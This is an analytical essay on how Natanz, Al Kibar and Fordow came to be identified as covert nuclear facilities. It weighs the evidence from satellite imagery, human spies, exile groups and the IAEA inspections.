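George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, is often quoted but is a much weaker witness. Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, called it "flat wrong" that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised American intelligence, but he gave no details. He also referred to reports from "last year", meaning 2003, but the Natanz disclosure was in 2002, so he may have misremembered the date or meant other reports. He was also defending himself. A week before the speech, David Kay, the former Iraq inspector, had told the Senate that the Iranian program had surprised the CIA, and Tenet's staff wrote the speech quickly in response,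 according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. Kay stood by his claim. Even if Tenet was right that the reports didn't surprise American intelligence, that doesn't show it had known about the building.

Unnamed intelligence sources later made a more specific claim to Newsweek, according to Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel*. They said American agencies had given policymakers the same information in classified reports well before the Council went public. Releasing those reports would settle the matter, but until then this is another anonymous claim from people with the same motive as Hibbs's officials.

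The evidence makes it very likely that the United States had located Natanz before August 14. It is less clear how sure analysts were of the site's purpose. Hibbs wrote that suspicions were hardening, which falls short of a firm identification. He also described imagery as only part of the basis for those suspicions, which leaves open what first drew attention to the site.

### Were insiders behind the American account?

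Lewis thought he had found an answer in Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer. Tinner worked for the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who secretly sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind wrote that American intelligence had recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

A source in Tinner's position could have told the CIA that Iran was buying centrifuge technology. This would have helped analysts guess what a large underground hall was for, though a supplier in Europe or Malaysia would not necessarily know where the machines would be installed. At most, then, Tinner's information would explain why the United States suspected a centrifuge program, and possibly how it identified the plant, but not how it found the location.

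The dates may rule out Urs Tinner. Lewis himself complained in *Urs Tinner* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) about the book's "appalling lack of citation", and the German press reports that supported it were about a shipment to Libya in 2003. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted Tinner, his brother and his father of helping Libya's weapons program. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family's contract with a CIA front company was dated June 18, 2003, ten months after the press conference. The father's testimony gave the impression that the cooperation began only then, and Urs did not contradict him.

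Tinner may have had an informal relationship with the CIA before the contract. According to Expatica, Douglas Frantz, who co-wrote a book on the Khan network, says that sources in American intelligence told him the CIA recruited Tinner as early as 2000. But the Tinners stood to gain from showing the judges that they had helped the CIA early and often, and they declined to do so, perhaps because they had promised the CIA their silence. The evidence about Tinner is too uncertain to support any conclusion about how Natanz was discovered.

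Other people may have filled the same role. In the 2004 speech, Tenet said that American spies had penetrated Khan's network over several years and that the network had offered its goods to Iran. The "procurement information" in Hibbs's article might therefore have come partly from human sources, or it might have come from intercepted messages and customs records.

In a 2004 speech, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, explained how foreigners had found out about Natanz. Paul Kerr quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006). Rouhani said that one or two employees of Iran's atomic energy organization were spies for other countries and had taken pictures at the site during the digging and at later stages. He also mentioned satellites and gave the Mojahedin some of the credit.

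Rouhani may have been repeating the guesses of embarrassed security officials, and he didn't name the countries or say when the spies reported. But if he was right, at least one intelligence service had photographs taken from the ground while Natanz was still a hole. Satellite analysts could have used those photographs to find the site, or they could equally have found it before the photographs arrived. Natanz is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that insiders come first, although Lewis's emphasis on the holes makes it seem like a good one.

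### Who told the exile group?

The group said it had uncovered Natanz itself. Jafarzadeh credited research by a Council committee, with help from the Mojahedin's "Command Headquarters Inside Iran", and Al Bawaba reported that the group cited sources inside the government. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *NCRI to Reveal New Information on Iran Regime's Terror Network* (2025) again attributed the group's information to a Mojahedin network with people inside state bodies.

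Many people believe instead that Israel supplied the material, a view the Christian Science Monitor reports without naming a source. According to Middle East Eye's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'*, a book by Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal makes the claim outright and presents the Mojahedin as a front for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Lewis also suspects a leak, but doesn't say from whom. He infers this from the timing, since the press conference came only seven to twelve weeks after the Americans briefed the IAEA.

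A government that wants a site exposed without revealing its own sources would have good reason to leak the information to an exile group eager for attention. The group's mistakes are harder to explain. The Americans suspected enrichment and had precise coordinates, while the group talked about nuclear fuel and gave directions from a village. Either the leaker withheld the two most useful facts, perhaps to hide where the information came from, or the group garbled what it received, or it gathered the material itself and had less to begin with.

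Rouhani's speech supports the last possibility. In his account, members of the Mojahedin traveled around the Natanz area, noticed that something was going on, got close to the site, took pictures and gathered more information by telephone. The Iranian government despises the Mojahedin (he used its standard insult, "hypocrites"), so he had little reason to exaggerate their competence. But he could only know what Iranian security had worked out, and a tip from a foreign service would have left no trace at the site.

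The two explanations are compatible. A foreign service might have told the group where to look, and the group's contacts might then have filled in the names and addresses. On the public evidence, the group probably collected at least some of the information itself, and nobody has shown that it started from a tip.

### How the Institute read the buildings

The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research organization in Washington, made the first correct public identification of Natanz four months after the press conference. Its analysts used what they called crude geographical information from the Council to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a seller of satellite images, and found a picture of the site from September 16, 2002. CNN broadcast the images on December 12.

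In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, published the same day, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) thought Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant but might be an enrichment plant. If so, the nature of the buildings suggested that it most likely used gas centrifuges. In *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, Lewis (2007) credits Corey Hinderstein as the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

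To identify Natanz, the Institute relied on both the image and "other sources", some of them confidential, whereas it said that it had confirmed the heavy water plant at Arak through photo interpretation. By that time the American suspicion was circulating among governments. The headline of Hibbs's article refers to a US briefing in October for the Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, about a suspected Iranian enrichment plant. An official who had heard that briefing could have told the Institute what to look for. Outsiders cannot tell how far the analysts would have got with the image alone.

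Several features in the picture did fit. Three months later, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) published a fuller study, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, which measured the two large underground halls at about 190 by 170 meters each. The walls were very thick. A road ran down into the excavation, and the entrance tunnel seemed shaped to protect the plant from a direct bomb hit. Six large buildings stood above ground in a fenced area. Their roofs had no exhausts or skylights, and each pair of buildings had its own air-conditioning system.

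None of these features proves that a building holds centrifuges. Huge buried halls suggest that the builders expected the plant to be bombed, and well-sealed buildings with their own air conditioning suit delicate machinery. A gaseous diffusion plant would have needed far more power and cooling. By March 2003 the analysts also knew what inspectors had seen, so some of their building labels, such as the one for the pilot plant, were probably based more on the inspectors' findings than on the satellite images.

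The images were more useful for estimating size. The two halls had a combined area of over 60,000 square meters, and at roughly one square meter per machine, Albright and Hinderstein estimated room for about 50,000 centrifuges. If each had a capacity of up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the full plant could produce up to 250,000. That capacity was consistent with both a civilian program and a weapons program. Iran said it wanted reactors with a total output of 6,000 megawatts, which would need about 600,000 units a year, while three bombs a year would take only about 10,000 units, or 4 percent of the plant's capacity.

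### What going public changed

According to Gerami and Goldschmidt, the IAEA had received briefings on possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, but its inspectors could not verify anything without physical access, which only Iran could grant. Under its agreement with the agency at the time, Iran did not have to admit inspectors to a new facility until six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran could therefore build the whole of Natanz and keep inspectors out without clearly breaking that rule, even if the agency had the site's exact coordinates.

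The publicity made it harder for Iran and others to stay silent. In September 2002, a month after the press conference, Iran told the IAEA that it was building new facilities for a nuclear fuel cycle. ElBaradei was due to visit both sites in December, but Iran asked for a delay until February.

The State Department's public statements changed more sharply. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran* reports that on the day of the press conference, a department spokesman refused to comment because the accusations involved intelligence matters. On December 13, the day after CNN broadcast the images, another spokesman said that Iran had been "caught constructing a secret underground site", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*. American officials had probably believed this for a year, but now they could cite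 a commercial image without revealing what their own satellites or agents had collected.

It is harder to establish whether the press conference caused the inspection. The August disclosure is a better candidate than the images, which can't have prompted the trip because ElBaradei had already planned it when CNN showed them. But the IAEA was already studying the sites by August, and the Arms Control Association could not determine when the agency first decided to ask for a visit. The agency might eventually have got in through quiet diplomacy, but there is no sign that Iran was preparing to tell it about Natanz before the Council named the site, and Iran's quick notification in September looks like a reaction. President George W. Bush later said that Iran's program was discovered because a dissident group "pointed it out to the world". The group did publicize the program, though Bush's own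 intelligence agencies had reason to object to the word "discovered".

Before the trip, people at the IAEA worried that it might embarrass them. One official in Vienna told Hibbs that the buildings could be empty, and wondered what ElBaradei would say to the world if they were. The agency's information suggested that an enrichment plant could not operate there for "a number of years at least".

Senior IAEA officials visited Natanz on February 21, 2003. The underground halls were years from completion, and Iran did not plan to start installing centrifuges there until early 2005, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). But a pilot plant in the above-ground buildings already held about 160 centrifuges, linked together and running without uranium. The officials also saw parts for another thousand. A State Department official told Kerr that the agency's officials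 were "taken aback" by how advanced the plant was. Kerr pointed out in Arms Control Wonk that the Americans may not have known this either.

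## How was the building at Al Kibar identified as a reactor?

American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, by the fall of 2006, but they couldn't tell what it was for. They learned in spring 2007 that it was a nuclear reactor, from photographs of the interior that Israel had apparently stolen from a Syrian official. Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007, before the reactor had run. As long as Bashar al-Assad was president, Syria denied that it had built a reactor. Inspectors first saw the reactor's fuel in 2026.

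### From suspicion to a building

The fullest official account is the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 24, 2008). Unnamed intelligence officials told reporters that in 2001 the United States had received information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians. This helped analysts understand older reports, and they concluded that the dealings had probably begun as early as 1997. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. By 2003 analysts judged the contacts to be probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but they did not know where to look.

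In 2005 U.S. analysts received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They searched images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. By the fall of 2006 they had marked it as an "enigmatic site," according to *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a U.S. State Department cable to American embassies.

Analysts located the building in imagery, with the help of a lead that narrowed the search from a country to a region. The officials refused to discuss their sources, and the 2005 lead could have come from an agent, an intercepted message or a shipping record. No insider is known to have pointed to the building itself.

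Analysts had also found the building too late to watch its construction, because the outside was already complete. The only good older images showed much the same finished box. It had none of the outward signs of a reactor, such as a massive electrical supply, large ventilation or, most importantly, a cooling system. In 2006 the lack of power lines just made the building harder to explain. It later became useful evidence, because a reactor without power lines could not be meant to generate electricity.

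Israel seems to have known even less. Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence at the time, put its knowledge of Syrian nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

### Matching the photographs to the building

Several dozen photographs, taken on the ground at different times during construction, settled the question. Some showed a steel liner wrapped in small cooling pipes, and then the same liner inside a reinforced concrete vessel. Another showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around a pattern of vertical tubes, which would hold the control rods and let operators change the fuel.

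These are the parts of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. Blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and carbon dioxide carries the heat away. A country can run such a reactor without an enrichment plant, and the spent fuel is a good source of plutonium. North Korea has one at Yongbyon, and the tubes in the Syrian photograph were arranged similarly.

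A photograph of a reactor vessel could come from anywhere, so analysts had to show that this vessel was inside the building at Al Kibar. First they compared photographs of the building's exterior with overhead images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. Then they worked outward from the interior. One official described following a crawlspace from beside the reactor to a wall with windows, where a ventilation duct left through one of them. The overhead image showed a duct coming out of the same window.

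The photographs also filled the gap in the satellite record by showing the building before workers added thin curtain walls and a light false roof. Without these, its outline resembled the Yongbyon reactor building's, and an analyst who saw it at that stage might well have recognized it. The builders had also chosen a site in a canyon and put up an earth mound to block the view from below.

President George W. Bush wanted certainty because American intelligence had recently been wrong about weapons in Iraq. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, describes the checks. The CIA compared the ground photographs with satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specializes in imagery, judged both sets valid, as did nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside specialist.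 A CIA team assigned to challenge the conclusion that the building was a reactor reportedly decided that it was either a real one or "a fake nuclear reactor."

Syria unintentionally provided a further check on October 10, 2007, when its crews blew up what remained of the building and exposed the heaviest concrete structures inside. The reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for heat exchangers and a probable pool for spent fuel were where a computer model based on the photographs had placed them. This match was evidence that the photographs had not been doctored, since no one could have faked the rubble.

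The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. At the time of the strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor, but their confidence rose afterward. They believed the plutonium was for weapons, but with low confidence, because they had found neither a plant to extract it nor any work on a warhead.

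Lewis, the arms control researcher who had disputed the exile group's claim to have discovered Natanz, thought the case against North Korea relied too heavily on the building's resemblance to Yongbyon. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he pointed out that Yongbyon was largely a copy of earlier designs, so Syria might have done more of the work alone. His objection concerns who helped Syria and does not affect the identification of the building as a reactor.

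### Vienna or London?

Makovsky gives the most detailed account of how Israel got the photographs. In early March 2007, Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for an IAEA Board of Governors meeting. While he was out, Mossad agents entered the home where he was staying and copied material from his computer in less than an hour. The material included roughly three dozen color photographs taken inside the building. On March 8, the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, presented the findings to the prime minister, Ehud Olmert.

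The German magazine Der Spiegel had published a different version in 2009, which placed the theft in London in late 2006. In that account, a senior Syrian official left his laptop in a hotel room, and Israeli agents installed software on it that let them copy its contents. According to Al Majalla, Bar-Zohar and Mishal tell a similar hotel story in their book on the Mossad but date it to July 2007.

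Any break-in in London that July could only have added to what Israel already had. Israeli officials had told Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, about the reactor on April 18, and Dagan took the photographs to Washington that spring. Der Spiegel's earlier date is harder to dismiss, and there may have been two operations. The Vienna version fits the known dates better, since Olmert saw the results within days. But it also relies on anonymous officials, who might want to protect the real method.

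What the haul contained is also in dispute. Makovsky writes that the photographs showed North Korean workers at the site. At the 2008 briefing, the officials showed a picture of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant beside Othman, and they could place it in Syria only by the license plates on a car. When asked for pictures of North Koreans at the reactor, one official replied that there was nothing "more compelling" than what he had shown. If Washington had clear pictures of North Koreans working inside the building, it is odd that it had only medium confidence in their involvement.

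In both the Vienna and London versions, Israel stole the material from a Syrian official's computer, so it did not come from a volunteer. The main risk was that someone had forged or planted it, and comparing the pictures with overhead images was a good way to test for that.

In August 2026, Yadlin told the broadcaster Al Sharq that Israel had obtained the interior images after "an operation with a Syrian scientist". He may have meant Othman, the victim of the theft, but the phrase could also describe a scientist who cooperated, in which case Israel had a human source as well.

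### Would the cooling pipes have revealed the reactor anyway?

Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, argued in a September 2008 speech that the photographs had only saved time. He conceded that a foreign partner's report first identified the building as a reactor, but American analysts had already marked it as suspicious. In spring 2007, Syrian crews laid pipes to the Euphrates for a massive cooling system. After that, he said, "there would have been little doubt" even without the report.

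The pipes ran up a canyon from the river to an underground tank, and a separate line returned the hot water. Analysts had also tested other explanations. An oil-fired power station would have needed fuel tanks and turbines, and a water-treatment or irrigation project would have needed pipes carrying water away from the site. The building had none of these, and their absence was at least partly visible from above. Together with ten years of reports about North Korean nuclear staff in Syria, some of whom were in the region in early 2007, this evidence made a reactor the obvious guess.

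However, Hayden was describing what his analysts would have concluded without the photographs, and they already had the photographs when the pipes were installed. An analyst who knows there is a reactor inside will see a cooling system where others might see a waterworks. After the strike, Syria began connecting the same pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometers away, and the Americans took this to be a cover story. If Syria had connected them to a plant from the start, the pipes would have been much less revealing. The briefing's account of the water system also drew on satellite images "together with ground photographs", so it's unclear how much analysts could have worked out from the satellite images alone.

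The reactions of outside experts show roughly how people judged the building without the interior photographs. In October 2007 the Institute for Science and International Security, which had identified Natanz, found the site in commercial images and suggested that it was a reactor. But its analysts were looking for one, because newspapers had already reported that Israel had bombed a partly built reactor. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, lists ElBaradei, still the head of the IAEA, among the early skeptics. Lewis remained unconvinced until April 2008, when he heard that officials would show Congress pictures of a reactor core. "Well, finally, some evidence," he wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008). None of these people had seen the secret reports on North Korea, so the comparison is a little unfair to Hayden.

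He also had a reason to play down the foreign contribution, since the speech celebrated his own agency's work. Lewis called himself "inherently suspicious" of such accounts. By the summer of 2007, CIA analysts would probably have considered a reactor the most likely explanation, with some of them sure of it. "Little doubt" is a stronger claim, and even with the photographs, the agency spent months confirming the identification.

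### What a delay would have cost

From the pipes alone, analysts could have recognized the reactor in late spring at the earliest, two or three months after Olmert first saw the photographs. If they had waited for the whole system to take shape, they would have recognized it in early August, when the pump house and pipeline looked finished from outside. American officials said that satellite images could show nothing more after that until the reactor started, and that they had to assume it could start at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

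The immediate loss from a late discovery would have been the chance to destroy the reactor before it became radioactive. Olmert feared that bombing a running reactor could contaminate the Euphrates. His defense minister, Ehud Barak, thought that a careful attack soon after start-up would avoid this, but Olmert won the argument. The State Department also told its embassies that a military option would have been "much more problematic" once the reactor was running. Even with a late discovery, Syria would not have had a bomb that autumn, since the reactor had not yet produced any plutonium and nobody had found a reprocessing plant.

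Governments act slowly even with excellent evidence. Olmert saw the findings on March 8, and Israel bombed the reactor six months later, on September 6. In between, the Israeli cabinet argued about whether to wait. Bush declined to attack even after the Americans had verified the photographs, because his agencies had only "low confidence" that the reactor belonged to a weapons program. If the same six months had started at the end of May, they would have ended in late November. Israel could surely have moved faster in an emergency, but its ministers would have had to risk a war over pipes and an unexplained building.

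The reactor would have been much easier to identify once it was running, because it would have returned warm water to the river. Overhead imagery would then probably have proved Hayden right, but too late to serve Israel's purpose.

How close the reactor was to starting is less certain than these dates suggest. Yadlin says Israeli intelligence expected it to start in about two months. The Americans had seen only the outside of the finished plant and believed Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. When a reporter asked in 2008 where the fuel was to come from, the officials had nothing they could share.

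### What the inspectors could prove

The United States told the IAEA about the reactor more than seven months after Israel had destroyed it. By then there was little to inspect, because Syria had cleared and leveled the site by the end of October 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). Al-Bab (2026) reports that Assad had told the BBC the building was "related to the military" and empty.

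Inspectors visited the site only once, in June 2008, and the samples they took contained particles of processed uranium. That November the agency reported that the building and its water supply resembled those of a reactor site, though it could not rule out a non-nuclear use. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli munitions, but the agency replied that the composition of the particles did not fit that explanation. Othman, whose computer had probably supplied the information that revealed the reactor, publicly rejected the agency's conclusion in February 2009.

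In May 2011 the agency went further and judged it "very likely" that the building was a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations. Syria said little in the years that followed, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). In 2012 it cited its security situation and promised a detailed answer later. It waited until 2024 to let inspectors take samples at other locations allegedly linked to the reactor. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported that one of these locations had natural uranium particles from chemical processing.

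The best-known technical dissent in those years came from Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian nuclear engineer and former senior IAEA inspector. In interviews that the journalist Gareth Porter published in 2017, he argued that the building could not have held a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. He said it was far too low, had no cooling tower and lacked the supporting buildings that such a reactor needs. He also argued that bombing a graphite reactor should have scattered graphite all over the site, but the IAEA's samples had not shown it.

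The objections about the building have reasonable answers. Analysts at the Institute had argued as early as 2008 that Syria had built much of the structure below ground to disguise its height. A reactor that draws its cooling water from a river doesn't need a cooling tower. Supporting facilities can be elsewhere, and a government hiding a reactor has good reason to separate them. The missing graphite was a stronger objection. Syria's cleanup might account for it, but that is hard to test because the cleanup would have removed the evidence.

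Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors the access he had refused. In July 2026 it told the IAEA about a site outside Damascus, where inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. According to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. A reactor the size of Yongbyon's holds roughly 50 tonnes, so Syria had about one full load. The agency concluded that Syria had made the fuel at a plant it had never declared. At Al Kibar, excavation uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency called consistent with a reactor.

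The fuel is very hard to reconcile with Abushady's view. Syria's only declared research reactor was a miniature one of 30 kilowatts, which had no use for tonnes of uranium metal. Inspectors checked the metal themselves, which matters because the new government wants better relations with Washington and so has a motive to expose its predecessor.

They also visited a store with large quantities of graphite, which Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) links to Al Kibar. The graphite could be spare material. If some of it was meant for the core but not yet installed, that would help explain why the samples contained so little graphite, but the reactor would also have been further from starting than American officials believed in 2007. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, favors their view and says the reactor was "almost completed".

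News reports differ on how firmly the agency now states its conclusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) treats the reactor as established, while The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* says the agency confirmed its earlier assessment that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The board evidently considered the matter settled, since it resolved without objection on September 9, 2026, that Syria was no longer in breach.

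The agency's report also linked one location to "planned reprocessing activities". American analysts had lacked such evidence when they rated their confidence in a weapons program as low. Grossi said that the reactor was of a type very efficient at making weapons material, but that intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

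The stolen photographs had identified one building, but inspectors did not see the fuel for another 19 years. Israel and the United States had been watching what was apparently the same store, under the name "Site 99", for about two years before the agency visited. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the site with the new Syrian government, the Syrians said they had not known it held nuclear material. How Israel found out is not public.

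## How did Fordow come to be recognized as an enrichment plant?

According to the most detailed account, a British agent with high-level access in Iran revealed in 2008 that the tunnels at Fordow, a mountain site near the Iranian city of Qom, were meant for an enrichment plant. Western intelligence agencies had watched the tunnels for years and mistaken them for military storage, whereas the analysts who found the building at Al Kibar knew that they couldn't explain it. The United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in September 2009. Documents that Israel seized in 2018 indicated that Iran had begun it years earlier than outsiders had realized.

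### A small plant inside a mountain

The plant lies deep under a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes two halls designed for a total of about 3,000 centrifuges, with eight cascades, or linked groups, in each hall. The halls at Natanz had room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, called Fordow "a small version of Natanz" that would keep enrichment going if someone attacked Iran's nuclear sites, according to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009).

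Fordow seemed too small to have a purely civilian purpose. NTI cites an estimate that 3,000 centrifuges would take 90 years to enrich one year's fuel for a standard power reactor. But FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* argued that the plant was also too small to be of great use to a weapons program. It suggested that Fordow might be one of several secret plants, and the only one outsiders had discovered.

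Satellite images showed far less of Fordow than of Natanz, whose halls were photographed before their roofs were finished. Fordow was built inside a mountain, so satellites could see tunnel entrances, building materials and a pile of excavated earth, but not the halls. Analysts could use the pile to estimate roughly how much space workers had dug out, but not to determine what the space was for. Centrifuges also release very little heat or gas, even in an ordinary building.

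Iran also had many similar tunnels. Paul Brannan, an image analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, told Global Issues that the Iranian military had "hundreds of these around Iran." Even if analysts had known of a visible sign that every enrichment plant shows and only one in twenty ordinary tunnels does, searching 300 tunnels for it would have turned up about 15 ordinary ones along with the real plant.

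Analysts are more likely to find an undeclared site in satellite images when they have a good cue about where to look. On September 25, 2009, the United States, Britain and France announced that there was a plant near Qom, and the Institute for Science and International Security identified the site in commercial images the same day.

### When did Iran start building?

The starting date mattered legally. In February 2003 Iran had agreed to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. On March 29, 2007, Iran said it was returning to the older six-month rule that had applied to Natanz, a change the IAEA never accepted. If Iran began the plant before that announcement, it broke the rules even by its own interpretation.

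Brannan used commercial satellite images to try to date the start of work on the enrichment plant. Images from June 2004, March 2005 and January 2006 all show two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of earth, with little progress over that time. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* (Brannan, 2009), he therefore suggested that Iran had dug an ordinary military tunnel and later chosen it for centrifuges. That November he found an image from June 10, 2006, which also shows no new work. By June 17, 2007, construction materials stood near the entrances. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) concluded that work on the plant began between those two dates.

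Iran told the IAEA that construction had started in the second half of 2007. The June picture contradicts this, but only by two weeks plus the time it took to bring in the materials, which Brannan estimated at several weeks and possibly months. Salehi had given an even later date, saying his organization began building only after it took over an ammunition dump in 2008. The US government put the start in 2006, according to NTI. The images can't resolve the legal question, because March 29, 2007, falls within Brannan's one-year window.

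The journalist Gareth Porter thought the US intelligence agencies had undermined their own government's date. In Common Dreams (2009), he cited their joint National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, in which they judged that Iran had probably halted covert enrichment work in 2003 and probably not restarted it through at least mid-2007. A source familiar with the full text told him that it mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the tunnels near Qom were under constant surveillance.

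This is weak evidence about when Iran started building, since the estimate could reflect only what the agencies had noticed, but it is much better evidence about what they knew. As late as November 2007, American analysts seem to have had many pictures of the tunnels without suspecting that they might hold centrifuges.

### The British agent

According to a 2023 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued nuclear weapons*, a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv in April 2008 and told the Israelis that Britain had a spy with high-level access to Iran's nuclear and defense secrets. Among the secrets the spy passed on was that the complex at Fordow housed an enrichment plant. Other Western agencies soon received the same intelligence.

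The article names the spy as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister whom Iran hanged for espionage in January 2023. Akbari was a decorated Revolutionary Guard commander and a hardliner who argued in official meetings that Iran should acquire a nuclear weapon. In 2004, part of his job was to convince foreign ambassadors in Tehran that Iran was not seeking one. According to the officials, he began giving nuclear secrets to Britain that year.

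Some parts of this account are better supported than others. There is some on-the-record support for the claim that Britain supplied the breakthrough and got it from a person. Yoni Koren, chief of staff to Israel's defense minister at the time, said in 2019 that the information about Fordow "shocked us" and that Britain's great contribution had always been human intelligence. A former senior German intelligence official, speaking anonymously, also described the sharing of the British report.

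Akbari's role is less certain. Three unnamed Western officials linked him to the Fordow intelligence, and two Iranians with ties to the Revolutionary Guard said that Iran had reached the same conclusion in 2019, with Russian help. Britain has never acknowledged him as its agent and declines to comment on intelligence matters. After his execution, Iranian state television broadcast videos in which he described his recruitment, but he said in an audio message that he had been coerced into confessing. His family denies that he was a spy but accepts that many of the dates and events in the videos were correct.

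The Western and Iranian sources had different reasons to talk, so their agreement is some evidence that their account is true. The two may not be fully independent, though, since either side could have been repeating what it had heard from the other. Akbari was probably the source, but the evidence for a British agent of some kind is stronger than the evidence that it was him.

The article also doesn't include the contents of the agent's report. He may have identified the tunnels, or described a plant near Qom that analysts then matched to tunnels in their files. Either way, the agencies already had images of the site but had mislabeled it.

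### Seventeen months between report and announcement

The three governments waited until September 2009 to go public, about 17 months after the British briefing, most likely because they had little they could show anyone in April 2008. The senior American official who briefed reporters on September 25, 2009 conceded that US intelligence had not seen construction consistent with an enrichment plant until early 2009. Commercial images fit this timing. Brannan found that the scale of the work had increased dramatically between 2005 and January 2009.

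Publicity in 2008 could also have backfired. Inspectors would have found an unfinished tunnel on a military base, and Iran could have called it a bunker. Even in October 2009 there were no centrifuges inside. The claim also conflicted with the intelligence estimate that Washington had released only months before the British briefing, and after the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, governments had good reason to want more than one man's word. Finally, an early announcement would have endangered the agent. Iran arrested Akbari later in 2008 on suspicion of spying for Britain but released him after four months. He had not confessed, and powerful friends had vouched for him.

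By the time of the announcement, the three governments had at least the agent's report and images of the later construction. The American official talked about the construction. The two kinds of evidence weren't fully independent, because analysts saw the signs of enrichment after learning from the British report what to look for. It is unknown whether they would have noticed the signs without it.

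Other insiders may have helped to confirm the report. Shahram Amiri, a young Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009, and WEKU (2011) reported that information later surfaced that he had defected to the CIA. Karim Sadjadpour of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that Amiri could have revealed much, because Iran compartmentalized its program to limit what any one person knew. Another possible source is Mohammad Hossein Tajik, an Iranian intelligence officer who told the journalist Shane Harris that he had started working with the CIA in 2008. In Ynetnews' *Inside the fatal double life of an Iranian cyber spy*, an account of Harris's article, Harris notes that Tajik could easily have known about Fordow. That is a guess based on Tajik's position and the dates, and Tajik does not seem to have claimed credit for the discovery.

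### Why did Iran write to the IAEA first?

Iran disclosed the plant before its accusers did. It told the IAEA in a letter on September 21, 2009, and Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown made their announcement in Pittsburgh four days later. (NTI's account reverses the order.)

The American official said Iran had written only because it knew that US intelligence had found the site. Porter pointed out that the US government was less certain in a set of questions and answers it issued the same day. Its answer to why Iran had decided to reveal the plant was "We do not know." Porter's own explanation was that Iran had kept quiet in 2007 because it feared an American attack, and that by 2009 the danger seemed lower.

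The four-day gap is weak evidence that Iran wrote because it feared exposure, since the three leaders may have chosen their date in response to the letter. The letter's early timing is better evidence. Inspectors found no centrifuges installed a month later, so nuclear material was probably still some way off, and the rule Iran claimed to be following may not yet have required it to disclose the site. Fear of exposure would explain an early letter well. Porter's theory can also explain one, but not why Iran chose that particular month. It is also unclear how Iran might have learned that the site had been discovered. Akbari's arrest in 2008 is an obvious possibility, but Iran would probably not have let him travel freely afterward if it believed he had revealed Fordow.

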